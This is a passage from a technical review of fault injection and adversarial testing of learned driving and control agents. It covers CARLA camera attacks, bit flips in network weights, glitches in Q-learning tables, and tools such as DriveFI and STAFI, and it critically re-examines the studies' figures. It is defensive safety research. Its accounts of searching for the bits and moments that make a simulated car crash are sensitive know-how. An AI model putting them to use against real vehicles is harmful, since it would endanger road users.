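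One of the four tasks was parking a simulated car. Thomas and colleagues trained agents for this task with SAC and with TQC, a related algorithm, and used two sets of tests. The easy set contained the random starting situations in which the original agent had stayed furthest from failing. For the hard set, a neural network picked situations in which it predicted the faulty agent would fail. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each set detected the fault.

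| Planted fault | SAC, easy | SAC, hard | TQC, easy | TQC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed discount factor | 80 | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Learning starts at the wrong time | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Too little training | 0 | 80 | 0 | 30 |
| Target network updated at the wrong rate | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

The target network is a slowly changing copy of the value network, used to keep training stable. Of these faults, only the one in the discount factor was detected in the easy scenarios. A training bug can therefore produce a policy that handles ordinary situations as well as a correct one and fails only in difficult ones.

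However, the hard scenarios had an advantage because the network that chose them had learned from the failures of the mutant under test. A tester who doesn't know which bug to expect can't prepare such scenarios. Some faults also made little difference in any scenario. When PPO agents learned to balance a pole on a cart, only 10 per cent of the faulty configurations were detectable even on the training scenarios.

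An agent that learns by imitation has no reward, discount factor or exploration to misconfigure, but its developers can still mislabel data, choose the wrong loss function or stop training too early. The statistical procedure would also work for such an agent, with these faults replacing the RL ones.

### An infinite value in a learning controller

Hardware can also disturb the learning process while it runs. Slooff and colleagues, who glitched the supply voltage and clock of a microcontroller, showed how this affects each part of Q-learning. Most of their agents stored the value of each action in a table and updated it by the rule

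Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

where α, the learning rate, determines how far each new experience moves the old value.

A glitch while the program read the reward r often made it read about 2.123 instead of 0 or 1, and sometimes a huge negative number or NaN. The stored rewards stayed intact, so the glitch affected only one update, but the result of that update went into the table. Other glitches hit the line of code that decides between exploring and taking the best-known action. In one test where the agent should always have explored, a voltage glitch made it take the best-known action in 17 of 20 attempts. Glitches during the update itself wrote wrong values straight into the table.

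With α = 0.1, each later update of the same entry removes a tenth of a finite error, so an error of 20 shrinks to about 0.1 after 50 updates. An infinite value stays infinite, because 0.9 times infinity is still infinity. It also spreads, because the rule takes the maximum over the next state's actions, so any action that leads to that entry's state becomes infinite too when its value is updated.

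Slooff and colleagues tested how a fault affects a traffic-light controller at one simulated four-way junction. Every five seconds, the controller observed the queue lengths and chose one of two signal phases. Its table had 512 entries, one for each combination of 256 queue states and two phases. They glitched the controller until one entry became infinite, then stopped glitching it and let it continue learning.

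The accumulated waiting time rose from about 133 seconds to about 19,500, a reported factor of 148. The average queue grew from about 7 vehicles to about 35, and the controller did not recover within the 100-episode run. About 20 of the 512 entries, less than 4 per cent, became infinite. This was enough to cause the failure because a jammed junction keeps returning to the same queue states, and those were the corrupted ones. The results are averages of three runs.

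They found no glitch that reliably made the trained controller choose the wrong phase. In one search, they tried 4,520 glitches in each of two states. None changed the phase, and nearly all crashed the device.

To protect the table, Slooff and colleagues kept three copies of it. The controller chose its action by majority vote and, after each update, compared the three copies of the changed entry and corrected any that disagreed. Of the 200 glitched updates, 72 corrupted the table, and the vote repaired all of them. The other 128 halted the device, so an attacker could still disable the controller. Slooff and colleagues did not measure traffic flow during these attacks.

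Triple redundancy cannot catch a wrong reward, because the program reads the reward once and uses it to update all three tables. The resulting wrong values are identical, so the vote accepts them. Triple redundancy also cannot catch a programming mistake, because the same faulty code updates all three tables. There is only one copy of the voting code, and the experiments did not include corrupting two tables in the same update.

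The study tested small controllers, not cars. CaRL and CLEAR finish learning before they drive, so faults of this kind threaten their training but not their decisions on the road, unless a developer lets them keep learning there. The study also tested a neural network, and glitches during a single training step turned all 340 of its weights into NaN. A developer would notice that at once in a driving network, but a finite error that slightly worsens the policy would be harder to spot.

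A programming mistake can also produce NaN values without any hardware fault. Thomas and colleagues list one such mistake in PPO, normalising an estimate over a single sample.

### Whether corrupted neurons and weights represent bugs

One practical advantage of injecting values, as Piazzesi and colleagues do, is that it is quicker than collecting real bugs. An injected value also acts immediately, whereas many bugs have no effect until a particular situation arises. Real faults in libraries and graphics processors also corrupt neurons, and the network then responds to a wrong value in the same way whatever caused it.

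The argument against this is that most bugs don't produce one wildly wrong number in an otherwise correct network. A bad reward or mislabelled data shifts all the weights slightly in a consistent direction, so the policy makes the same mistake whenever a similar situation comes up.

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared both kinds of injection with 86 real bugs in image classifiers and similar networks. For each bug, they made mutants of the corrected version by planting faults before training or by changing the trained network, for example by adding noise to weights or setting neurons to zero. They then checked which test inputs exposed the mutant and which exposed the real bug in the faulty version.

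Let m(t) be the share of training runs in which input t exposes the mutant, and f(t) the same for the real bug. Two numbers describe how well they match:

coupling = Σ min(m, f) / Σ m
overlap = Σ min(m, f) / Σ max(m, f)

If a mutant fails on ten images, and the real bug fails on those ten and 90 others, the coupling is 1 but the overlap is 0.1.

Faults planted before training had higher typical coupling than changes to the trained network for 56 of the 86 bugs and higher overlap for 64, counting ties in their favour. These differences were statistically significant, but neither method closely reproduced the real bugs. Typical overlap was about 0.15 to 0.25 for the various faults planted before training and below 0.2 for changes to the trained network.

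All 86 bugs in the study were in the training data or the training program, which biased the comparison towards planting faults before training. The study doesn't show how well changed neurons represent a defect in a library or in memory. Its networks were classifiers trained on fixed datasets, so it is still unknown whether the result holds for RL-trained policies or for driving. The tool that changed the trained networks kept only those that were still fairly accurate, so its changes were much milder than overwriting neurons with values up to 10,000.

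Random changes to neurons and weights simulate damaged memory reasonably well, a faulty software library roughly, and mistakes in training poorly.

The obstacle to a better model of training mistakes is the computing time that retraining takes. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which retraining networks took about 150 times as long as changing trained ones. The procedure of Thomas and colleagues requires 60 training runs to test one type of bug at five strengths, including ten runs of the correct program. For an agent like CaRL, at 300 million samples per run, that would be 18 billion samples. Bugs in image preparation, coordinate conversion and timing need no retraining, so a tester can put the actual mistake in the running agent instead of imitating it with random weights.

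## One complete campaign on a simulated driver

The best-known campaign that combines adversarial attacks with injected faults comes from the University of Florence. Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2021) presented it at SAFECOMP in *Attack and Fault Injection in Self-driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*. In some drives they altered the camera images with one of four attacks, and in others they overwrote numbers inside the network instead.

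### The driver

The target was the waypoint agent of Chen and colleagues, who describe both its training stages as imitation. They mention reinforcement learning only as something to combine with their method in future work.

During training, Chen and colleagues rotated the first network's map by up to 5 degrees and shifted it by up to a metre to teach the network to return to its lane. For the camera-based network, they blurred the images, changed the colours, added random noise and dropped pixels. The agent was therefore trained on random image changes, but not on changes computed to mislead it.

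For every image, the first network gave the second one waypoints for all four navigation commands, whereas a recorded drive provides them only for the command the car was following. In a town and weather not encountered in training, a version of the agent trained with neither the extra waypoints nor practice on its own driving completed 16 per cent of the test routes. Adding the extra waypoints raised this to 96 per cent, and adding the practice as well raised it to 100.

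### The benchmark

Piazzesi and colleagues based their drives on NoCrash, a CARLA benchmark with 25 fixed routes per town. In the original version, a drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time and has no collision above a set threshold. The time limit assumes an average speed of 5 km/h, so a 500-metre route is allowed six minutes. An attack that only slows the car will therefore rarely make the drive fail. Running a red light does not count as a failure.

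Chen and colleagues trained the agent in CARLA's Town 1 and kept Town 2 for testing. NoCrash covers both towns, with no traffic, regular traffic or dense traffic, in six kinds of weather.

The agent's score depends heavily on these conditions. In Town 2, with weather familiar from training, it completed 100 per cent of routes without traffic, 94 per cent with regular traffic and 51 per cent with dense traffic. CARLA's built-in autopilot, which works from the simulator's exact data, completed only 60 per cent in dense traffic, so the agent's camera network can't be responsible for all its failures in those conditions. These figures are for CARLA 0.9.6. On version 0.9.5, the agent completed 89 per cent of routes in dense traffic.

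Piazzesi and colleagues modified the benchmark and fixed the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. With the same seed, a golden run and an attacked run can start in the same situation, although they soon diverge.

### Connecting the attack library to the agent

The attacks came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library from IBM. Its attacks on classifiers are written for a model that takes an image and returns one score per class, but the driving network takes an image, a speed and a navigation command, and returns five waypoints.

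Piazzesi published code that bridges this gap, written for his bachelor's thesis. It works as follows:

1. The program loads a second copy of the network for the attack to use.
2. At each time step, it stores the car's speed and the navigation command in global variables, which the network's code can read directly. The forward function, which computes the network's output, then needs only the image as an argument.
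3. The attack takes the current image and returns an altered one.
4. The driving network processes the altered image. The modified forward function puts the five waypoints, each with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, into a single row of ten numbers.
5. The agent turns the row back into five points, projects them onto the road and passes them to its controllers.

To switch to another attack, the user changes one word in the code. The attack never changes the speed input or the command for where to turn, so the agent always receives the correct values for both.

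The same code differs from the published description of the agent in its braking threshold. Chen and colleagues give the threshold as a target speed of 2 km/h, but the code calculates target speed from positions in metres and times in seconds, so its threshold of 2 is apparently 2 m/s, or 7.2 km/h. At that threshold, the car brakes when its waypoints are on average no more than a metre apart. The code also sets the steering to zero during braking, so an attack that bunches the waypoints together in a bend could send the car straight on.

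Wong and colleagues put printed patches in the scene and did not change any agent code, so their results are easier to apply to an agent as its developers released it. In the Florence campaign, the attack is part of the driving program, so a tester has to check that the modifications alone do not change how the car drives. Golden runs with the modified forward function but no attack would test this.

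### Results of the four attacks

Piazzesi and colleagues made 120 golden runs and 120 runs with each attack.

| Injection | Completed | Collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (golden runs) | 96 | 19 | 5 |
| HopSkipJump | 62 | 56 | 2 |
| Spatial transformation | 97 | 18 | 5 |
| Basic Iterative Method (BIM) | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| NewtonFool | 20 | 99 | 1 |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two from 120. These drives probably ran out of time.

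BIM made the car crash in every run, including on routes it normally completed. NewtonFool reduced the number of completed runs by about four fifths and HopSkipJump by about a third. Nearly all the additional failures were collisions. The stopping patches of Wong and colleagues instead halted the car before it finished its route.

The agent failed 24 of its 120 attack-free golden runs, so not every crash under attack is due to the attack. There were 56 collisions under HopSkipJump, 37 more than the 19 without it.

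These totals also don't show how many successful drives each attack turned into failures. A tester could use the fixed seed to count them if each attacked drive began in the same situation as a golden run. For spatial transformation, the totals of 96 and 97 might mean that the attack had no effect on any drive, or that ten successful drives failed and eleven failed drives succeeded. A table pairing each attacked drive with its golden run would distinguish these cases.

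Piazzesi's thesis code comes with a smaller set of results, from 12 runs per attack on a different set of routes.

| Injection | Completed | Collision | Timeout | Red lights ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (golden runs) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HopSkipJump | 6 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Spatial transformation | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| BIM | 0 | 12 | 0 | Not applicable |
| NewtonFool | 3 | 9 | 0 | 13 |

The agent stopped at every red light in the golden runs but ignored several under HopSkipJump and NewtonFool. The counts do not show which of the two attacks did more harm at junctions, because a car that crashes early reaches fewer lights. This may be why there is no figure for BIM, under which no car finished its route.

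The two experiments agree fairly well on three of the attacks. In both, the car completed about half of its drives under HopSkipJump, a sixth to a quarter under NewtonFool, and none under BIM. But they conflict on spatial transformation. In the small experiment, the car completed 7 of 12 drives under this attack, compared with all 12 golden runs. By Fisher's exact test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

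### Ten coordinates treated as ten classes

ART's classifier attacks treat each output as the score of a class and take the class with the highest score as the model's answer. This agent's ten outputs are instead image coordinates, scaled from −1 to 1. The code doesn't give the attack a correct answer, so the attack presumably uses the network's own prediction, which is whichever coordinate is largest.

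The code suggests how the attacks were meant to change the waypoints, but only a record of the waypoints during the attacks could confirm this. Suppose the car is driving on a straight road at 5 m/s. The waypoints are half a second apart, so they lie 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 and 12.5 metres ahead. Their horizontal coordinates are all close to 0, and their vertical coordinates, measured downwards from the middle of the image, run from about 0.52 for the nearest waypoint to 0.20 for the farthest. The largest of the ten coordinates is therefore the vertical position of the first waypoint, and the attack treats this as the class to change.

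NewtonFool's target is the probability of a random guess, which is 0.1 for ten classes. If the attack treated the first waypoint's coordinate, 0.52, as a probability, it would try to move the waypoint up the image until the coordinate was 0.1. The waypoint would then be 8 pixels below the horizon, which the agent would interpret as about 30 metres ahead. If the other waypoints stayed where they were, the target speed would rise from 5 to about 25 m/s. The same error would make a stationary car drive off at a red light. This is consistent with the 13 ignored lights, but other errors could have caused them.

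BIM would push the waypoints in a similar direction if Piazzesi and colleagues combined it with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. To increase this loss, the attack lowers the largest coordinate and raises the other nine. The first waypoint moves away from the car, the later ones move closer, and all five shift to the right.

The formula that converts image positions to road positions greatly magnifies small errors near the horizon. A waypoint one pixel below the horizon maps to a point about 265 metres ahead of the car, and one pixel above it maps to a point about 273 metres behind. The controller limits the damage by treating all target speeds more than 1 m/s above the current speed the same way, but a car that keeps accelerating in town will still soon crash.

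HopSkipJump stops looking for larger changes once a different coordinate is the largest. In the example, the second waypoint would only have to appear slightly lower in the image than the first. Both could still be about 3.6 metres ahead, which would leave the target speed almost unchanged. An attack can therefore meet this criterion without affecting the car. This may be one reason HopSkipJump caused fewer crashes than the gradient-based attacks, although its 56 collisions show that the altered images often had larger effects.

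The campaign therefore does not measure how vulnerable this agent is to an attack designed for driving. To measure that, or to attack an RL-trained agent with continuous commands, a tester would need one of the losses for continuous actions. The attacks in ART fit better where an RL policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, like the drone in the study by Wan and colleagues, because changing which action scores highest then changes the action taken.

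### The size of the perturbations

Piazzesi and colleagues ran BIM with a perturbation limit ε of 0.2. What this means depends on how the program represents a pixel:

| Scale of the image when the attack changes it | Largest change, in brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 0.2 |
| 0 to 1 | 51 |
| Normalised, red channel | About 12 |

The attack would be invisible on the first scale. On the second, it could change a mid-grey pixel of 128 to any value from 77 to 179, which a person would easily notice.

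Judging by the code, the second scale is probably the right one. The network normalises the image by subtracting averages such as 0.485 and dividing by values such as 0.229, which makes sense only for pixels between 0 and 1. This normalisation happens inside the forward function, so the attack works on the image before normalisation.

If so, BIM had a very large limit. In the earlier linear example, that limit would let the attack shift the steering output by up to 3.7, when the range from full left to full right is only 2. The 120 crashes show that the agent cannot withstand a strong perturbation at every step. Repeating the attack at several lower limits would show how small a perturbation can still make it crash.

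Only BIM had a fixed ε that it could use in full, so the results table cannot be used to rank the methods.

For spatial transformation, the limits on rotation and shift determine how much harm the attack can do. Tight limits leave the altered image nearly the same as the original. The attack may also have failed to find a different class. In the straight-road example, shifting the image sideways by 8 pixels changes the horizontal coordinates by only about 0.04. The vertical position of the first waypoint is still by far the largest number, so the attack would find no change of class and might return the image unaltered.

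That would explain the campaign's result even if the agent does not tolerate a slipped camera. The conflicting result from the thesis could come from different settings, different routes or chance. A direct test would rotate and shift every image by a fixed amount, without any search, and record how the driving changes as the amount grows.

### Faults in neurons and weights

In the second half of the campaign, Piazzesi and colleagues used PyTorchFI to overwrite neurons and weights with random values from several ranges, and ran each scenario five times. They report that the faults, like the attacks, could lead to wrong decisions and seriously endanger the car, and they conclude that such agents need protective measures and extensive testing.

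The reported golden runs are a poor baseline for the runs with faults, because they used scenarios v1 and v2 while the runs with faults used v3 and v4. Even without a fault, a drive in v3 may be easier or harder than one in v1. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a change in traffic alone reduced the agent's success rate from 100 to 51 per cent.

Each of the five runs accounts for 20 percentage points of the success rate. The agent failed a fifth of the 120 golden runs, which had no injected faults. At that rate, about a quarter of all sets of five fault-free runs would include at least two failures. Three successes in five runs are therefore weak evidence that a fault had any effect.

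The injected values were also very large. A number drawn uniformly from the range ±10,000 has an average size of 5,000 and only a 1 in 10,000 chance of lying between −1 and 1, so such a test covers almost no moderate errors.

These values also don't correspond to single flipped bits in a 32-bit weight. For any weight between 0.00004 and 1, flipping the top exponent bit gives a value far above 10,000, and flipping any other bit leaves it smaller than 2. The range is plausible for other faults, since a Float16 weight can reach values in the thousands and a programming mistake can write any number.

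### One persistent fault or a new one at each step

The paper is ambiguous about timing. Piazzesi and colleagues write that they inject faults "at each simulation step", but they also refer to "one persistent fault". Both phrases are correct if the program chooses a location once and overwrites it at every step. The first phrase would also fit a program that draws a new random location at each step. The code Piazzesi published with his thesis doesn't settle the question, because it covers only the camera attacks.

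This difference affects how often harmful faults occur and how long they last. The agent's code assumes ten steps per second, so a one-minute drive has 600 steps. Suppose one location in a hundred is harmful. If the location stays the same, one drive in a hundred has a harmful fault, which lasts the whole minute. If the location changes at every step, the average drive has six harmful faults, each lasting a tenth of a second.

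Faults in weights can also accumulate, because a changed weight stays changed until it is restored. If the program picked a new weight at each step without restoring the previous one, the network would contain up to 600 wrong weights by the end of the minute. The crash rate from such a drive could not be compared with the rate for a single fault.

### A later test of the same agent

In the closest follow-up, *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues in the United States and Canada corrupted the weights of the same imitation-trained agent in CARLA. Their design avoids several of the difficulties, though they did not repeat the Florence experiments.

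Before each drive, the researchers flipped two bits in one 32-bit weight and saved the damaged network to a file, which the agent then used for the whole drive. The location and duration of each fault are therefore clear. They kept the map, starting position, goal, weather, starting speed and random seed the same for every fault. They also made golden (fault-free) runs in the same scenario, a curved road in cloudy weather with no vehicle ahead. The car never had an accident in the golden runs, and it crossed a lane marking in 1 per cent of them.

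With 1,000 randomly chosen faults, the car had an accident in 5.9 per cent of drives. Trouble usually began within the first two seconds. Schmedding and colleagues counted a hazard when the car left its lane far enough and fast enough to pass their thresholds. Every car that did so went on to crash, which they attribute partly to the agent's lack of alerts or safety checks.

The 5.9 per cent figure is close to what one would expect if a single bit position caused most of the accidents. Flipping two of a weight's 32 bits at random hits the top exponent bit 6.25 per cent of the time. This is an inference, but it fits another of their experiments, in which flipping one exponent bit caused more hazards than flipping one fraction bit.

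The location of the fault also matters. When Schmedding and colleagues injected faults into weights chosen from the 500 they estimated to be most important to the network's accuracy, 12 per cent of the drives ended in an accident. When they chose from the top 50, 14 per cent did. In this agent, selected faults caused accidents about twice as often as random ones, but most faults of either kind did no visible harm.

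Some faults have no effect because the agent isn't using the damaged part. The network has a separate final layer for each of the four navigation commands, so an error in the left-turn layer doesn't matter until the car has to turn left. In one drive with such a fault, four of the five waypoints were correct and one was clearly wrong. The agent fitted its steering arc to all five, but this did not average out the error, and the car took the corner too wide and hit a wall.

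The same damaged network can also crash the car in one drive and not in another. Schmedding and colleagues examined four faults more closely, each in a different layer. Three led to an accident in every drive, and the fourth, in one of the last layers, did so in 84.7 per cent of drives. A tester therefore needs repeated drives to learn how dangerous a single fault is, and with only five can easily miss an effect that occurs only in certain traffic or on certain bends.

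A tester would have to measure the accident rates again for an RL-trained agent, because its most important weights may be elsewhere. An agent without separate layers for each command would also lack one of the ways this one masks its errors.

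## Choosing where and when to inject

If a campaign chooses fault locations and injection times uniformly at random, most of its drives test faults that have no effect. Many bit flips barely change a weight, the network masks many of the remaining errors, and on an empty straight road the agent usually has time to correct a bad command. According to Zhao and colleagues, a production driver-assistance network has more than 53 billion possible locations for a double bit flip. Testing each location in one 60-second drive would take about 100,000 years of simulated driving, and would still test it at only one moment.

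The number of failures that random injection exposes depends on the agent and how long the faults last. Schmedding and colleagues saw accidents in 5.9 per cent of drives with random double flips, but their agent had no safety checks and each fault lasted the whole drive. With more safeguards and shorter faults, weeks of random testing may expose no failures.

### DriveFI and the safety potential

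Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, presented DriveFI, a tool that predicts which faults will be dangerous before simulating them. They tested NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. In both, neural networks recognise objects, and separate modules combine the sensor data, plan a path and control the car, so neither system is a single policy trained by RL or imitation.

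For comparison, about 5,000 experiments over several weeks injected faults at random and produced no hazard. A hazard was defined as the car coming within 1 metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or straying more than 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane. Of 2,400 faults injected into DriveAV's graphics processor, 1.9 per cent changed a driving command and 7.35 per cent made the software crash or hang.

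Several things limited the effects of the random faults. These systems recalculate their commands 60 to 100 times a second, so a correct value usually replaces a wrong one before the car reacts. They combine camera and lidar data and track objects over time, so one wrong detection matters little. A PID controller smooths sudden changes in the commands, and many scenes had nothing nearby for the car to hit.

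The cars also corrected errors that got through. In one drive, Jha and colleagues corrupted the throttle for 30 consecutive frames, and the system then braked until the extra speed was gone. In another, 30 corrupted frames occurred so late that the car could not stop safely.

A camera-based policy such as the waypoint agent has fewer of these protections. It has no lidar to compare with its camera, and because it runs at ten steps per second, each wrong command lasts six to ten times as long.

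To find the moments when a fault would matter, DriveFI calculates the safety potential δ, the distance the car would have to spare if it braked now:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop at the maximum comfortable deceleration. DriveFI calculates δ both along the road and sideways, and treats the lane boundaries as obstacles. The car is in a safe state if both values of δ are positive.

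In one example, the car is travelling at 33.5 m/s (about 120 km/h) and accelerating when another vehicle starts to move into its lane, which reduces δ from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then changes the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car speeds up, δ becomes negative, and braking can no longer prevent an accident.

A rough calculation shows why the timing matters. On a straight road, the stopping distance is v²/2a, so a car at 33.5 m/s with an assumed deceleration of 5 m/s² needs 112 metres. Going 0.3 m/s faster adds 2 metres, which is the whole remaining margin. A wrong command that adds 2 m/s² of acceleration would produce that increase in 0.15 seconds. To use up the original margin of 20 metres, the car would have to gain almost 2.9 m/s, which would take about 1.4 seconds. A system that runs 30 times a second would issue more than 40 new commands in that time.

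### Predicting the effect of a fault

DriveFI predicts δ with a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving system, for example from the planned throttle to the smoothed throttle to the next speed. Each variable has a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables that point to it. Jha and colleagues fitted the weights to simulated drives with and without random faults.

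The selection then works as follows:

1. Run the scenario without a fault and record all the variables at every time step.
2. Pick a time step and a fault, and set the affected variable to its corrupted value. Variables that do not depend on it keep their recorded values.
3. Calculate the most likely speed, heading and steering angle at the next time step.
4. Use these to calculate the stopping distance and δ.
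5. If δ was positive before the fault and the predicted value is zero or less, add the fault to the list.
6. When all the combinations are done, inject the listed faults in the simulator, one per drive.

In the second step, the network has to treat the corrupted value as an intervention. In ordinary driving, a high throttle tends to go with a clear road, because the system accelerates when the road is clear. If the network treated a corrupted throttle value of 0.6 as an observation, it might infer that the road was clear. DriveFI prevents this by removing the arrows that lead into the corrupted variable.

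Jha and colleagues used 41 types of fault, such as full throttle or an obstacle that disappears from the system's data. Each type could be injected at any of 2,400 time steps per scenario, which gives 98,400 possible faults. Simulating them all at nine minutes each would take 615 days. DriveFI selected 561 faults from three Apollo scenarios in under four hours. In the simulator, 460 of them (82 per cent) led to a hazard, and 95 per cent of those hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian.

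The 460 faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 time steps. One scenario had none, because no other vehicle was in the car's lane. In the other two, the critical moments were when the system first detected a pedestrian and when the car started braking. In one of these two, the car was also vulnerable in turns where it had no vehicle to follow.

This makes the result of the random injections less surprising. If 1.9 per cent of faults change a command and 0.94 per cent of moments are critical, only about one random fault in 5,500 changes a command at a critical moment, assuming that the two are independent and that both figures apply to the same system. Even then, the command has to change in the harmful direction.

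Jha and colleagues report a speed-up of 3,690 times, which is 615 days divided by four hours. But the 615 days cover one scenario, while the four hours cover three and exclude the roughly 54 hours needed to simulate the 561 selected faults. Correcting for both gives a factor of about 760, which is still large but doesn't account for the drives needed to fit the network.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The random processor faults were injected into DriveAV and the selected faults into Apollo, because a software mismatch prevented processor injections on Apollo. The faults that DriveFI rejected were also not all simulated, so it is unknown how many dangerous ones it missed.

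The safety potential depends only on the car's motion and surroundings, so a tester can calculate it for an RL-trained agent too. The Bayesian network is harder to apply to such an agent because it needs meaningful intermediate variables, such as the distance to an obstacle. An end-to-end policy lacks these, so the tester could model only its observations, waypoints and commands.

### Triggers from a hazard analysis

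A tester can also work out the dangerous moments by hand. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, did this for OpenPilot with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). This method starts from the accidents to avoid and works back to the commands that could cause them:

1. List the accidents, such as a rear-end collision.
2. List the hazards that can lead to them, such as following too closely.
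3. For each command, ask when it would create a hazard. A command can be missing, unnecessary, badly timed or of the wrong duration.
4. Describe each such situation with variables that the software can measure, and use it as the trigger for an injection.

For example, accelerating is hazardous if the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and the headway time is below a safe value of 2 to 3 seconds. Headway time is the distance to that vehicle divided by the car's own speed. When both conditions hold, the tool corrupts an input that could make the car accelerate.

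Rubaiyat and colleagues injected faults into camera images, lane positions, radar data and the car's own sensors. In every drive, the car started at 60 mph behind another vehicle, which behaved in one of five ways. They ran the same set of faults twice, once using triggers to start them and once starting them at random times.

| | STPA triggers | Random times |
|---|---|---|
| Planned injections | 5,640 | 5,640 |
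| Faults activated | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Drives with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per activated fault | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per planned injection | 23.3% | 29.0% |

The paper concludes that the triggers increased hazard coverage, the share of activated faults that led to a hazard. But the random campaign produced more hazards in total, because the triggering situation never arose in about a third of the guided drives. Guided faults also stopped when the situation ended, whereas random faults continued until the end of the drive.

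Whether the triggers caused hazards more often than random timing depended on the type of fault. Of the activated faults that put rain on the images, 93 per cent caused hazards with the triggers and 68 per cent at random times. When the radar failed to detect the vehicle ahead, the figures were 8 and 33 per cent. The random faults lasted longer, which may explain this reversal. A tester would have to give triggered and random faults the same duration to isolate the effect of timing.

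OpenPilot's vision software was not open source at the time, so Rubaiyat and colleagues used a lane detector with a small neural network instead. The lane results therefore describe this detector combined with OpenPilot's controllers. OpenPilot is a driver-assistance system rather than an RL policy, but the triggers depend only on distances and speeds, so they would work for any driving agent.

### Location and timing in STAFI

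STAFI, the 2026 framework by Zhao and colleagues, combines rules of this kind with a search for harmful bits in OpenPilot's network. The search begins by ranking the weights on recorded drives. The importance of a weight w is

I(w) = (g · w)²

where g is the gradient of the error in the predicted path with respect to that weight. To a first approximation, g · w is how much the error would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.01, whereas a weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 10 scores only 0.0001, despite its much larger gradient.

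The search keeps the 100 highest-ranked weights and looks for the bits in them that most distort the predicted path in a chosen direction. It measures the distortion by how much farther ahead the path extends when the goal is unwanted acceleration, or by how far it shifts sideways when the goal is steering. It flips each candidate bit in turn, keeps the flip with the largest effect, and repeats the process with that flip in place.

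Zhao and colleagues restricted the candidates to the upper 16 bits of each weight. The first round therefore has 1,600 candidates and the second 1,599, so finding a pair takes about 3,200 trials instead of 53 billion. The search can miss a pair of bits that do harm only together. It can also miss weights that have little effect when intact, even though flipping an exponent bit could make one of them enormous.

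The timing rules match the type of error to the situation. If the headway time is below a limit such as 2.5 seconds and the car is closing in, STAFI activates the bits that cause acceleration. If the car is close to the left or right edge of its lane at speed, STAFI activates the bits that steer it toward that edge. The car starts at 35 mph, 50 metres behind another vehicle, which is a headway of 3.2 seconds. At that speed, the first rule applies once the gap closes to 39 metres.

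The experiments covered five kinds of error (acceleration, steering left, steering right, and acceleration combined with either steering error) in four traffic scenarios. Each combination was run 20 times, for a total of 400 closed-loop simulations. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues flipped the sign bits of two weights picked at random from the whole network, from the 50 most important weights, or from the 20 most important. The table gives the percentage of drives with each outcome and the average time from injection to hazard.

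| Time of injection | Bits | Following too closely | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision | Seconds to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (golden runs) | None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Random | Random | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13.9 |
| Random | Top 50 weights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17.7 |
| Random | Top 20 weights | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Random | Searched | 31 | 68 | 21.5 | 59 | 6.5 |
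| By rule | Random | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.4 |
| By rule | Top 50 weights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10.7 |
| By rule | Top 20 weights | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 6.6 |
| By rule | Searched | 42.25 | 76 | 24.5 | 61 | 3.6 |

Most of the gain came from choosing where to inject. Each simulation ended at the first accident, so the two collision columns can be added to give the accident rate. With random timing, the searched bits caused accidents in 80.5 per cent of drives, compared with 3 per cent for the best alternative. Using the timing rules instead raised the rate for the searched bits only to 85.5 per cent.

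Timing had a clearer effect on hazards. With the searched bits, the rules increased the share of drives in which the car followed too closely from 31 to 42.25 per cent, and hazards occurred almost three seconds sooner. The rules did not change how often random bits caused hazards or accidents. For bits in the 20 most important weights, the rules reduced the accident rate from 3 to 1.5 per cent, a difference of six drives that may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that the rules increased hazards and accidents with every method.

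The experiment probably makes timing look less valuable and location more valuable than they are. The random times all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, when the car was already moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead. The search also had an advantage because it could flip exponent bits as well as sign bits.

STAFI's main reported result is that it uncovers 29.56 times as many critical faults as the strongest baseline. This ratio matches the sum of STAFI's two hazard rates, 42.25 and 76, divided by the corresponding sum for the baseline, 3 and 1. It therefore counts a drive with both hazards twice and doesn't measure how many different faults were found. If the search always returns the same bits for the same kind of error, STAFI may have tested as few as five pairs of bits across the 400 drives.

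The network tested is part of a driver-assistance system, not a policy trained by RL. A tester could run the same search on an RL-trained agent, using its waypoints or commands to measure the effect of each flip.

### Searching for the failures of an RL policy

Testers can also search for situations in which an RL agent fails without a corrupted weight or command. STARLA, from *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), searches for episodes, the sequences of states and actions that make up a run. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, explains that STARLA targets unsafe behaviour, even when the agent earns a high reward. For example, a car that ignores a stop sign may earn more reward because it arrives sooner.

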